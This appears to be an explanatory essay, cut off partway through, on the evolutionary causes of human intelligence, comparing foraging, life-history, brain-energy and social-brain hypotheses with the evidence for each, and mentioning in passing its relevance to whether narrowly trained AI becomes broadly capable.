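# What human intelligence was selected for, and whether narrow training can produce broad ability

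## What it means to say that intelligence was selected for something

Humans reason, plan, learn and talk far better than any other animal, and biologists and psychologists have long disagreed about why this capacity spread. Some think it spread because it helped with a few survival tasks, above all hunting. Others think it helped in many parts of life at once, including health, long life, child-rearing, alliances and mating. The dispute is now also relevant to artificial intelligence, because people who ask whether an AI trained on a narrow task will turn out broadly able often cite human evolution as the precedent.

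The argument goes back to Alfred Russel Wallace and Charles Darwin, who announced their discovery of natural selection together in 1858. In *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870), Wallace argued that natural selection could not have made the human brain. He reasoned that selection keeps a change only if it helps its bearer at the time, and improves an organ only far enough to beat the competition. He took brain size to be perhaps the best single guide to mental power, and foragers had brains nearly as large as a philosopher's. So, as far as anyone then knew, did prehistoric people. Yet Wallace thought a forager's daily life required little more intelligence than wolves need to hunt in a pack or foxes need to bury food for later. The forager therefore had "an organ quite disproportionate to his actual requirements". Wallace found the ability to do geometry and arithmetic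 especially hard to explain, since abstract notions of form and number could have been of no use to early people. He concluded that a superior intelligence had steered human evolution, much as breeders had steered the dray-horse's.

Before the first version of this argument reached him in 1869, Darwin wrote to his friend Wallace in *Letter no. 6684* that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own and my child". After reading it, he replied in *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869* that he differed "grievously" and saw no need for any additional cause. He gave his reasons in the second chapter of *The Descent of Man* (reproduced in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology). Even the simplest human societies he knew of had weapons, traps, rafts and canoes. They also had language, and fire, which makes tough roots digestible and poisonous ones harmless. Darwin borrowed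 the American philosopher Chauncey Wright's remark that even the smallest command of language might take more brain power than the greatest skill at anything else.

Wallace's argument needed two premises: that foraging demands little thought, and that selection never produces a capacity beyond present need. Darwin's list rightly challenges the first. In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) refers anyone who doubts the value of reasoning in prehistoric life to ethnographers' accounts of how foragers hunt and gather. But Darwin's list does not include algebra, and Pinker raises a modern form of the puzzle by asking why people can do science, mathematics and law when their ancestors had no occasion to practise them and would not have had more descendants by doing so. His answer is that people apply faculties that evolved for physical and social problems to abstract ones,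 through metaphor and combination. Whether the second premise holds depends on what selection is and what it acts on.

### Fitness and its components

An organism's fitness is its expected contribution of descendants to later generations. The contribution is "expected" because fitness doesn't depend on luck, so identical twins have the same fitness even if lightning kills one before she has children. The definition refers to later generations because a couple with six children who all die young contributes less than a couple with two who thrive. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2001) discusses several challenges to the simpler definition of fitness as expected number of offspring, but that definition is close enough for most of what follows.

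Field biologists can seldom count descendants over many generations. *Contextual modulation of social and endocrine correlates of fitness*, a paper on a sex-changing fish, explains that they usually count an individual's surviving offspring instead, or measure a fitness component, which is one part of fitness, such as survival or the number of young produced in a set period. Components are multiplied together because an animal has to get through every stage. *No inbreeding depression in laboratory-reared individuals of the parasitoid wasp Allotropa burrelli* calculates its fitness index as the product of success in parasitising a host, success in producing offspring there, mating success, fecundity and the proportion of daughters. The index works only for group averages, since several of its terms are yes-or-no for any single wasp.

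Improving one component of fitness can also worsen another. *Role transformation of fecundity and viability* compared houseflies with and without resistance to an insecticide. Survival from egg to adult mattered most to fitness in one strain, and fecundity mattered most in the other. In the strain where survival mattered most, it limited egg production and female longevity. A trait that improves one component may therefore not improve overall fitness, and a study that measures only one component can be wrong about whether the trait raises or lowers fitness.

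Female longevity is a fitness component in the housefly study, and health and long life contribute to human fitness too. Survival to adulthood depends heavily on good health, which also affects births and the care of children. A longer life can give people more time to have children, but years after the last birth add to fitness only through what an older person does for children, grandchildren and other kin. Pinker suggests that human lives are long because our lineage shifted resources from reproduction towards bodily upkeep, so that adults had time to make up for the resources used in a long childhood. If so, long life is part of the reason it was worth spending so much on learning.

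The claim that intelligence evolved only for survival is ambiguous. It might be about components of fitness, meaning that intelligence helped people stay alive but didn't help them have more children or keep those children alive. Or it might be about tasks, meaning that intelligence helped people get food and escape danger but helped with little else. Either reading can easily be true when the other is false. Skill at getting meat may help a hunter live longer, but it may also help his wife bear more children and help more of them survive. Tact may win an ally who shares food in a bad season, in which case a social skill has helped someone survive.

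The dispute worth having is about which tasks intelligence was selected for. The narrow view holds that most of the selection came through a small set of tasks, chiefly foraging, whichever components of fitness the food then improved. The broad view holds that several kinds of task each added a substantial share. Evidence that intelligent people are healthier does not decide between these views until someone shows what those people did that kept them healthy.

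### Selection for a trait and selection of a trait

Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *for* a trait from selection *of* a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection of a trait when organisms that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. His example is a toy that sorts marbles through a filter with round holes. If every round marble happens to be red and every square one some other colour, only red marbles come through. There is then selection of red marbles, but the selection is for roundness, because a round green marble would also have passed.

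Sober was answering the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that the theory of natural selection could not ground such distinctions because there is no Mother Nature to do the choosing and there are no general laws about which traits raise fitness. Sober replies that selection for a trait is an ordinary causal fact, which biologists can establish, as they do when they show that farm pests were selected for resistance to DDT. He grants that no law makes a trait such as large size better in general. A proper generalisation has to specify the environment, which includes climate, predators, parasites and the population's own other traits. Those other traits matter in the human case because cleverness about tools is more useful to an animal with free hands. "Selection for intelligence" is therefore shorthand for selection for intelligence in a creature with a certain build and way of life.

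*From Toys to Games* uses the sorting toy, in which colour is tied to shape, to argue that two linked traits can evolve in parallel even if only one of them affected survival and reproduction. The other is a by-product, a trait or ability that evolved because it is tied to something else that selection favoured. In living things, the link is often pleiotropy, in which one gene variant affects several traits.

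Intelligence may have been a by-product of selection for something else. If some harmful mutations damage many organs at once, including the brain, then selection against poor health would raise intelligence even if thinking never helped anyone survive. Alternatively, intelligence may have been selected for, with mathematical ability as a by-product. This possibility is the gap in Wallace's second premise. He asked what use geometry was to early people and, finding none, ruled out selection. But selection for some ability that people used every day could also have produced the capacity for geometry. Wallace knew of explanations of this type, and considered and rejected one for the loss of body hair, but he did not try one in his passage on geometry and arithmetic.

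Calling mathematics a by-product removes the need for a guiding intelligence, but it explains little without specifying which selected ability produced it. An ability to build and test models of unfamiliar situations might also make algebra possible, while an ability to judge the flight of a spear would not obviously do so. How many other abilities emerge as by-products depends on how general the selected ability was, and this is where the narrow and broad views most need evidence.

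Three questions are easy to run together here:

- What did selection favour in the past? The answer lies in the causes of survival and reproduction among people long dead, and the evidence for it is indirect.
- What does intelligence pay now? Researchers can measure this, in money, health, years of life or children, but in surroundings that include schools, hospitals and contraception.
- What can intelligence do as a by-product? Chess and calculus belong here, and their usefulness today is no sign that anything like them was useful in the Pleistocene.

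Answering one of these questions gives at best a clue to the others. If the most intelligent people in a modern country have the fewest children, that is a fact about present selection. Their ancestors may or may not have had more descendants because they were intelligent.

### How small gains add up

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard to settle by observation. In the example, 60% of newborns reach adulthood, each adult has six children, and 60% of those children survive. People whose ability is one standard deviation above average, which is higher than about 84% of the population, do slightly better on each of these three measures.

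| Fitness component (invented figures) | Average ability | One standard deviation higher | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival to adulthood | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.7% |
| Births per adult | 6.00 | 6.05 | 0.8% |
| Survival of each child | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.7% |
| Surviving children per newborn (the product) | 2.16 | 2.25 | 4.2% |

The third row represents what a more able parent does for a child, with the child's own ability held constant. Otherwise the same advantage would count twice, once in the parent's fitness and again in the child's.

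The effect in each row is small, but 4.2% is a strong selective advantage. To detect a rise in survival from 0.60 to 0.61 by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would have to compare two groups of more than 37,000 people each, far more than any forager population that anthropologists have followed. A field study that finds no survival advantage for abler foragers therefore rules out a large effect but provides very little evidence about one of this size.

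The figure also doesn't subtract the disadvantages of a large brain. Pinker lists several: the energy that neural tissue burns, a female pelvis compromised by the need to pass a large head, injury at birth and in falls, and the exposure of such a complex organ to mutations and parasites. If the brain behind that extra standard deviation of ability reduced fitness by 3%, the net gain would be 1.2%. If it reduced fitness by 5%, selection would act against intelligence even though intelligence helped in every row of the table. A list of the benefits of intelligence therefore cannot show that selection favoured it. Measured rates of survival and birth are better evidence because they already reflect part of the harm. For example, a mother's death while delivering a large-headed baby lowers the figures.

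### From selection to evolution

Selection within a generation changes the next one only if children resemble their parents. The breeder's equation expresses this in its simplest form:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the trait's average in the whole population and its average among those who become parents, with each parent weighted by number of surviving children. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from gene effects that add up and pass from parent to child. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. If heritability is zero, the trait does not evolve, however large S is.

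The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports a subtler version of the point from the philosopher Samir Okasha. Even when a trait is associated with having many offspring, and offspring generally resemble their parents, there may be no evolutionary response if the parents with many offspring are the ones whose offspring don't resemble them. The practical worry for intelligence is similar, since abler parents might raise more children because they grew up well fed, which is not genetically inherited.

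The invented figures give a fitness advantage of 4.2% per standard deviation of ability. If fitness rises linearly with ability, S is 0.042 standard deviations. If heritability is 0.5, R is 0.021, and the average rises by a full standard deviation in about 48 generations, or some 1,300 years. Brains in the human genus grew over about two million years, and at that constant pace the total gain would be roughly 1,500 standard deviations, which is absurd. So the net advantage of intelligence cannot have stayed near 4% for long. Its disadvantages must have nearly cancelled its benefits most of the time, or selection came in bursts, or heritable variation kept running low. Over most of human prehistory, the benefits of intelligence only slightly outweighed its disadvantages, so a modest extra benefit from a new source could have been enough to favor higher intelligence.

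### What the tests measure

Most of the modern evidence about intelligence comes from mental tests and depends on a statistical finding called the positive manifold, which is that scores on different tests all correlate positively. People who do well on vocabulary tend to do better than average on mental rotation and on recalling strings of digits. General intelligence, or *g*, is the factor that summarises this tendency. In the simplest model, each test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. If one set of loadings reproduces all the correlations fairly well, a single number per person captures much of what the tests have in common.

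*g* is therefore a measured pattern, and its causes remain open. One process at work in every test would produce it, and so would many separate processes that overlap or feed one another. *g* also describes differences between people, while Wallace's puzzle concerned what nearly all people share and apes lack. The differences need not have the same history as the shared capacity. For example, selection has plainly acted on the number of human legs, yet hardly any of the variation in that number is genetic, because selection removed the genetic variation. Finding that *g* predicts some outcome within a population shows that differences in ability affect that outcome, or go along with something else that does, but it doesn't show how the shared capacity arose.

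### Two meanings of "narrow"

The word "narrow" is also ambiguous, and this causes the most confusion when the argument moves from humans to machines. A narrow objective is a single measure of success, such as winning a game, predicting the next word of a text or leaving descendants. A narrow environment is a small or uniform range of situations in which to achieve it.

Natural selection favors reproductive success in every species, which is about as narrow an objective as there could be. The tapeworm's ancestors pursued it inside other animals' guts, while ours had to cope with shifting climates, unfamiliar plants, wary prey and other people. We therefore can't predict from the objective alone how broad a species' abilities will be. Hunting also looks narrow if we consider only the meat, but a hunter must know about weather, terrain, weapons, companions and the habits of a dozen kinds of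 animal. Someone who holds that hunting made the human mind may thus be describing a narrow objective pursued in a very varied environment.

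## The case for hunting, gathering and survival

The claim that hunting made the human mind took its classic form in 1968, in Washburn and Lancaster's *The Evolution of Hunting*. The two anthropologists argued that human hunting depends on tools but is a whole way of life, and that its success dominated human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years. They thought this long duration was perhaps the best sign of hunting's importance. On its own that is weak evidence, because people were also talking, raising children and dealing with rivals over the same period. Later researchers proposed more specific links. Wood and Gilby's *From Pan to Man the Hunter* lists traits that various hypotheses trace to hunting and meat sharing, including large brains, long childhoods, small guts and complex cooperation.

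Modern defenders of the view usually include gathering as well as hunting, since digging up a deep tuber or opening a palm trunk can also take skill. They argue that such food was hard enough to get that reasoning and years of learning helped, and rich enough in energy to support a large brain.

### What a tracker must infer

Wallace thought a forager needed little more intelligence than a wolf. In *The Art of Tracking*, Liebenberg (1990) drew on fieldwork with Kalahari hunter-gatherers to argue that trackers reason much as scientists do.

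Suppose a hunter finds antelope prints in sand. Their shape and size indicate the species and perhaps the animal's age. Crumbled edges, or insect trails across the prints, show roughly how long ago it passed, and the spacing shows whether it was walking, running or limping. When the ground turns stony and the prints stop, the hunter has to guess what the animal was doing, and the guess must fit the hour, the heat, the wind, the terrain and the habits of that species. If the antelope was looking for shade before noon, it probably went to the trees beyond the ridge and should have left fresh prints in the soft ground beneath them. The hunter walks straight there to look. Fresh prints there support the guess. If there are none, the hunter goes back to the last clear sign and tries another explanation.

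Liebenberg calls this kind of work speculative tracking. The tracker infers an unseen cause from its effects, works out what else should be true if the inference is right, and checks. In *Tracking Science* (2013), Liebenberg asks how the human mind could have evolved the ability to reason scientifically if hunter-gatherers didn't need it to live, a puzzle close to Wallace's. He answers that they did need it, because they had to track. The skill also extends beyond prey. Lenssen-Erz and Pastoors describe how three San trackers examined prehistoric human footprints in the French cave of Tuc d'Audoubert.

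Field observations confirm that hunting requires extensive knowledge. Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000) report in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* that Ache men over 35 in Paraguay had hunted across nearly 12,000 square kilometres of forest, whereas a male chimpanzee covers about 10 in a lifetime. Between 1980 and 1996, the Ache hunters in the sample killed at least 78 species of mammal. Hunters in the South American groups the researchers studied lured monkeys by imitating their calls, smoked animals out of burrows and built scaffolds of branches to reach prey in the canopy. Tracking also protects the Ache. They can often tell from a jaguar's footprints and movements that it is stalking them, and they then wall the camp with brush and take turns keeping watch overnight.

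The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff (2015) finds much of Liebenberg's account plausible but calls the last step, from tracking to science, "very debatable". His doubt is reasonable, because a tracker tests a guess about one animal on one afternoon, while a physicist tests a law meant to hold everywhere. If the same mental ability serves both, it must be quite general, and it would have helped early people with much besides tracking. Selection could have favoured it for any of those uses. Tracking is therefore a counterexample to Wallace's claim that foraging takes little thought, but it does not establish that selection favoured intelligence because of foraging.

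### Why difficult food might favour large brains and long lives

Kaplan and colleagues offer a more complete theory, which starts from how hard different foods are to get. They call food "collected" if a forager can simply pick it up, "extracted" if it lies underground, in a shell or behind some other protection, and "hunted" if it moves. Across ten foraging societies, people got on average 8% of their calories from collected food, 32% from extracted and 60% from hunted. Chimpanzees spent about 95% of their feeding time on collected food, mostly ripe fruit. Calories and feeding time are different measures, but the weight of meat eaten shows a similar contrast. Foragers ate roughly 270 to 1,400 grams per person per day, and chimpanzees ate about 10 to 40.

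Learning to obtain difficult food takes years, and someone else has to feed the learner in the meantime. By the age of 15, children in three foraging societies had eaten more than a quarter of the food they could expect to eat in their lives, and had acquired less than 5% of the food they would ever acquire. Adults could make up the difference because skilled adults bring in far more than they eat, but that surplus comes late. Someone who died soon after learning to hunt would never replace the food they had eaten while learning. Long learning therefore strengthens selection for whatever keeps adults alive, and a longer life makes still more learning worthwhile. In *The emergence of humans*, Kaplan and Robson (2002) accordingly treat the large brain as an investment, with losses early in life and gains later.

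The 2000 paper expresses the argument in a formula for the energy that an organism can put into reproduction over its life:

W = e^(−μt) × (1 − λ) × P / (μ − g)

Here *t* is the age at which growth ends and reproduction begins, and μ is the yearly death rate. P is how much food the organism produces at the start of adulthood, and *g* is the yearly rate at which production then grows through learning on the job. λ is the share of energy spent on staying alive. The first term, e^(−μt), is the chance of surviving to reproduce. A longer childhood raises P but lowers that chance. Spending more energy on survival lowers μ but leaves less for growth and births.

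In this model, selection lengthens childhood until one more year would raise adult production by a percentage equal to the yearly death rate. According to Kaplan and colleagues' survival figures, a forager aged 15 can expect to live another 39 years, and a chimpanzee of that age another 15. If the death rate is constant, those figures correspond to 2.6% and 6.7% a year. A chimpanzee should therefore begin breeding once another year of preparation would add less than 6.7% to its adult food production, while a human should wait until the gain falls below 2.6%. A long life also makes learning in adulthood more valuable. If production grows by 1% a year after maturity, lifetime production is 64% higher than it would be without growth at the human death rate, but 18% higher at the chimpanzee rate.

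Longevity is thus part of the hunting theory, which also includes more direct ways the new diet kept people alive. A large carcass is worth sharing, so people who are ill or injured can still eat. Ache who had shared more of their food received help from more people when they could not forage. Foraging in larger parties protected children from predators, as did fire and weapons. Kaplan and colleagues describe their evidence for these survival benefits as suggestive. Shared food may also have raised fertility. Forager women have their next child about 41 months after one that survives, compared with about 67 months for chimpanzees. A finding that intelligent people live longer, or that their children do better, would therefore not count against the hunting theory.

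The model shows that long preparation and long life reinforce each other, but it does not show that hunting was the difficult thing people learned. Kaplan and colleagues use "embodied capital" to mean whatever an organism builds up during development, including strength, immune function, knowledge, skill and social networks. P could rise because a young person learned to track, or because that person learned to make allies who shared food. The brain is not a separate quantity in the formula either. The claim that hunting drove the process depends on field evidence about which skills take longest to learn and what people gained from them.

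Researchers disagree about what hunters gained. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and her colleagues, who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, argued that a hunter can't keep a large carcass from other people, so hunting does little to feed his own family and may serve mainly to win mates. Kaplan and colleagues replied that the Ache shared game widely on forest treks but kept more for preferred partners when they lived on reservations, which suggests that hunters can control who eats. They acknowledged that the question needed more data. If Hawkes is right, selection could still have favoured skill at hunting, but part of the benefit would have come through mating.

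Hawkes also helped develop a rival explanation of long human lives, the grandmother hypothesis. It holds that women came to live well past their last birth because older women fed their grandchildren. Childhood then lengthened because adult life had lengthened, not because children needed more years to learn. Hawkes and Blurton Jones point out that the Hadza's year-round staple is deeply buried tubers, which young children are not strong enough to dig up effectively. Older women dig about as fast as younger adults and spend more time at it. Kaplan and colleagues object that this theory explains neither the large brain nor why men live about as long as women. They add that among the Ache and the Hiwi of Venezuela, women past childbearing age bring in less than half as much food as adult men. The two theories make different predictions about why adults forage better than children. If adults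 do better only because they are bigger and stronger, there is little reason to think that the demands of foraging lengthened childhood by rewarding learning.

### Strength, practice and age

In 2002, anthropologists reported paying Hadza volunteers to take tests of foraging skill that could separate the effects of practice from those of body size. None of the tests showed any effect of practice. Men and women dug tubers equally efficiently, although they spent very different amounts of time digging in daily life. Children who had spent years away at boarding school dug and shot arrows at targets as well as children who had spent their whole lives in the bush. People of different ages who attempted to climb baobab trees did equally well.

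These results are strong evidence against practice as the reason adults dig or shoot better than children. But none of the tests required anyone to find a wild animal and get close to it. Gurven, Kaplan and Gutierrez (2006), in *How long does it take to become a proficient hunter?*, divided hunting into stages to see which improve late. They collected reports of 420 hunting trips by 59 men and boys among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, and held archery contests. Body size accounted for most of the improvement with age in hitting a stationary target, which agrees with the Hadza result. It also accounted for most of the improvement in noticing smells, sounds, tracks and droppings. Directly encountering and killing important prey required much more skill, which hunters took another 10 to 20 years to develop after reaching adult size.

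Noticing a track is thus relatively easy, but learning to use such signs to make a kill takes years. This fits Liebenberg's account, in which the hard part is working out where the animal has gone, although stealth and patience might also improve for decades. None of the Tsimane hunters had been to school, so differences in schooling can't explain why the older men outperformed the younger ones. But the Tsimane carried shotguns on 56% of hunts and brought dogs on 54%, so hunters with spears may become proficient at different ages.

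Koster, McElreath and colleagues (2020), in *The life history of human foraging*, assembled a far larger body of evidence, with 23,747 hunting records from 1,821 people at 40 sites. They could not observe skill directly, so they estimated it from harvests, allowing for hours worked and, where records permitted, for group size, dogs and firearms. In their model, skill at age *x* is

S(x) = e^(−mx) × (1 − e^(−kx))^b

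The term with *k* rises with age as hunters gain knowledge and strength. The term with *m* falls with age, and *b* sets how much the rising term matters. On average, skill peaked at 33, but the average hunter had 89% of his maximum skill at 18 and did not fall below that level until after 56.

The table compares these estimates with the earlier figures from Kaplan and colleagues. Percentages are shares of the adult maximum.

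| People and measure | Age 10 | Age 18–20 | Age at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ache men, meat per hour of hunting | 1% | 25% | mid-30s |
| Hiwi men, meat per hour of hunting | 16% | 50% | 30–35 |
| Hiwi women, roots per hour | 15% | – | 35–45 |
| Average hunter at 40 sites, estimated skill | – | 89% | 33 |

Part of the contrast comes from what each team measured. In Koster and colleagues' model, a given difference in skill can produce a larger or smaller difference in meat. If harvests rose with the cube of skill, for example, a hunter with 89% of maximum skill would bring home 70% of the maximum harvest. The Ache are also unusual, so an account of human evolution based mainly on them would exaggerate how late hunters mature. They peaked at 37 in the larger study, while the Matsigenka of Peru and the Wola of Papua New Guinea peaked at about 24 and the Valley Bisa of Zambia at 45.

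The 40-site results weaken the claim that hunters go on improving greatly through early adulthood, but they are consistent with much of Kaplan and colleagues' theory. An 18-year-old has already had a long childhood in which to learn, and the results do not show how much worse he would hunt after a shorter one. High skill from 18 to 56 also gives hunters a long time to make up for the low productivity of childhood, as the theory requires.

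The results cannot show whether learning or growth produced the skill, because *k* combines knowledge, strength and mental ability in one number. Most sites also recorded hunters of different ages at one time instead of following the same people for decades. None of the 40 communities lived by hunting or foraging alone. Skill varied widely within communities, with some hunters having only half the skill of others. Selection could act on these differences, but Koster and colleagues did not measure how much of them intelligence explains.

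### A brain on an energy budget

Field studies show what present-day foragers find difficult, but we can only guess from these studies why their remote ancestors evolved larger brains. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) calculated how large a brain should evolve under different conditions. In the calculation, a female has a certain amount of energy at each age. Some of it maintains the tissue she already has, and the remainder goes into growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn and remember skills that bring in more. If her brain is too small, she runs short of food, and if it is too large, it takes energy that could have gone into reproduction.

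In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female may face four kinds of challenge in getting energy. She may work against nature, either alone (an ecological challenge) or with partners (a cooperative one). She may also compete against another individual or, with her group, against another group. González-Forero and Gardner varied the mixture of challenges to find combinations that produced both a brain and a body of modern human size. They found a match with 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals.

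These percentages are shares of the challenges that individuals face, so the 30% for cooperation does not mean that cooperation produced 30% of the human brain. In the model, cooperation makes brains smaller. The researchers explain in a companion article on the website The Conversation that cooperating individuals can rely on one another's brains and so need less brain of their own. Without any social challenges, brains would have grown even larger than ours. Competition did not make brains larger either. According to *The human brain from ecology and seemingly culture*, another account from the research team, outdoing a rival came to require such an enormous brain that individuals did better to reproduce early instead of competing.

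This is good evidence against the once-popular idea that a social arms race necessarily leads to human-sized brains. It is weaker evidence for hunting, because the model contains no prey, tubers or tracks. "Ecological" covers any skill for getting energy from nature without a partner, which could include cooking or storing food as well as stalking an antelope. The Conversation article lists cooperating with friends to hunt big animals as a social problem. Much of the hunting that Washburn and Lancaster had in mind could therefore be the type of challenge that shrinks brains in the model.

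The result also depends on how quickly the benefit of learning diminishes. In every version of the model, a new skill adds less when a person already has many. If the benefit falls steeply, even a hard environment does not produce a human-sized brain. Brains reach human size only if people can keep acquiring useful skills as they grow. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that people could do this by learning from knowledge that others have accumulated, such as how to make fire. But the model does not include teachers or traditions. The rate at which the benefit diminishes is an assumption, so the model can show that continued learning matters but not where the skills came from.

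### Larger brains without direct selection for them

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) later used the same kind of energy budget to model evolution step by step. Starting from brains and bodies like those of australopiths, the small-brained relatives of early humans, the model recovered the adult brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. Larger brains evolved in the model without any direct selection for brain size.

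Direct selection on a trait is the effect on fitness of changing only that trait. In the model, a female's fertility is proportional to her number of preovulatory follicles, the sacs in the ovary in which eggs ripen. A larger brain with the same number of follicles would not give her more children, so brain size is not under direct selection. But in a demanding environment where learning keeps bringing benefits, mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to raise the follicle count, so selection for follicles enlarges the brain. *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, by González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, calls the human brain in this model a spandrel, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin's term for an evolutionary by-product.

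In this model, a larger brain contributes to success, unlike the colour of the marbles in Sober's sorting toy. Brain tissue supports skills, skills bring in energy, and a body with more energy can grow more follicles. When González-Forero and Gómez-Robles include these indirect effects, selection on brain size is usually positive early in the simulated evolution and slightly negative late in it. Sober would ask whether larger brains caused their owners to reproduce more, and in the model's early period they often did. The finding that there was no direct selection for brain size therefore does not imply that intelligence was useless to the people who had it.

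It also follows largely from how the model defines fitness. Only follicle count is under direct selection, so a woman gains no direct advantage from escaping a leopard by quick thinking or from keeping a sick child alive. The model excludes men, who are most of the hunters in Kaplan and colleagues' account. The model can show that large brains could evolve without such benefits, but that does not mean the benefits were absent or small.

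González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model's course with fossils. It matches the later growth of brains in our own species' lineage fairly well, but Neanderthal brains reach full size much too early, and the brains of *Homo habilis*, an early member of the human genus, swing between 400 and nearly 1,000 cubic centimetres, outside the fossil range. Oddly, the model's Neanderthals have brains 45% larger than those of *Homo erectus* but only 7% more skill, because the calculation assumes that they needed more energy to keep memories. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that later species may have learned more complex skills instead of a greater number of them. They have tested only this one model, and they present it as an account of how the human brain could have evolved. A model in which skill also prevented deaths or won allies might fit the fossils equally well.

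## The case for social life, shared knowledge and mate choice

People need intelligence for more than getting food. They also have to deal with rivals, learn from their elders, win partners and keep babies alive. Researchers have proposed each of these as a main reason human intelligence evolved.

### Rivals who are also clever

In a social group, the intelligence each animal needs depends on how much the others have, so selection for more can continue even if the environment stays the same. If one ape hides fruit, the others gain by watching where it goes, and it then gains by leading them the wrong way first. Finding a buried tuber, by contrast, does not get harder as the people looking for it get cleverer. Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey made early arguments of this kind for primates. An animal also gains by remembering who helped whom, because it can then choose better allies.

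Robin Dunbar, who developed this idea into the "social brain hypothesis", calculated the neocortex ratio for 38 primate genera in 1992. This ratio is the volume of the neocortex (the brain's folded outer layer) divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with higher ratios lived in larger groups. A group of 10 contains 45 pairs of animals and a group of 50 contains 1,225, so keeping track of every relationship would become much harder as groups grew. But animals may not track them all. *How can we use social network analysis*, a review of research on chimpanzees and gorillas, says that researchers still don't know enough about why larger groups are more complex.

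DeCasien and colleagues (2017) challenged the social hypothesis. In their sample of 144 primate species, diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Fruit-eaters tended to have larger brains for their body size than leaf-eaters. One explanation is that fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so finding it takes memory and planning. Defenders of the social hypothesis can reply that a rich diet provides the energy for a large brain without being the reason an animal needs one.

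A later study found that both factors mattered. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, modelled the evolution of brain size in 128 species with an equation that, slightly simplified, is

dy = −α(y − θ)dt + b dx + σ dB

Here *y* is the logarithm of brain size and θ is the best value of *y* for a species' diet and social life. The first term moves *y* towards θ at a rate set by α. The second is the immediate effect of a change in body size, *x*, and the third is random change. Body size alone explained about 80% of the variation between species. Diet, mating system and group size together explained about a third of what remained.

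In this model, a shift from females living apart within one male's range to groups in which both sexes have several mates would triple brain size over the 73 million years of the primate family tree. Switching to a diet of leaves while living in such groups would nearly halve it, although the standard error of that estimate is almost as large as the effect. Doubling the group size would shrink the brain by 2.7%, a small effect that seems to come entirely from lemurs and their relatives. Group size, Dunbar's own measure of social life, therefore did not predict larger brains in this sample, but the type of group did.

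### Why the answer depends on the data

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers measured. Of the 17 earlier studies that Grabowski and colleagues list, five measured the whole neocortex. All five found that some measure of group size had an effect, but none compared more than 43 species or genera, and two tested only social explanations. The studies with the largest samples measured the whole brain, and their results conflict.

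The results also depend on the statistical method. Most recent studies assumed, in effect, that a species' brain adapts instantly to a new way of life. Grabowski and colleagues allowed for a delay, but the result for lemurs and their relatives depended on how long it was. A leaf diet reduced the best brain size by 28% if brains took 4.4 million years to evolve halfway to it. If adaptation was much slower, the effect disappeared.

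Pooling different kinds of species can also hide a pattern. Suppose three apes live in groups of 10, 20 and 30 and have neocortex ratios of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4, while three monkeys live in groups of 20, 40 and 60 and have ratios of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4. Larger groups go with higher ratios among both the apes and the monkeys, but a single line fitted to all six species slopes downwards. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* argues that real primate data fall into separate grades like these. It also reports that in monkeys and apes, bodies grew first, and brains then grew well beyond what the larger body would predict. The paper links this extra growth to social skills, but the timing alone would also fit a change in diet.

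Comparisons in other animals have given mixed results. Among carnivores, an apparent link between social life and brain size disappeared when researchers left out the dog family. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* also found no link for the whole brain, but found one for the cerebrum, which includes the neocortex. More recently, *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* supported the social hypothesis by comparing wild fish of the same species. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* reached the opposite conclusion for octopuses, squid and their relatives, and pointed out that earlier research had focused on animals that resemble humans.

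Brain size is only a stand-in for ability. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* criticises both the social and the ecological hypotheses for relying on whole-brain volume, and examines two prefrontal regions instead. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* tests ability directly in monkeys with different kinds of social life, and finds little difference in how well they understand what others see or know.

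The primate evidence makes it likely that social life contributed to larger brains, but it does not show how much. It also does not explain why only humans developed abilities such as algebra, since many other animals have clever rivals too. In González-Forero and Gardner's calculations, competition between individuals did not produce a human-sized brain.

### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

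Pinker argues that humans have succeeded because they can reason about cause and effect and so invent what they need wherever they live. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, reply that no individual is clever enough to do this. They argue that people survive on know-how built up over generations and learned mostly by copying. Boyd and colleagues were explaining how a tropical forager came to live almost everywhere on land, though their account now also features in debates about AI.

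One of their cases is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now Arctic Canada. Boyd recounts in *Culture* that when food ran short, the men tried to walk out, and all 129 died. Yet the Netsilik Inuit, whose name for the main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived there for centuries.

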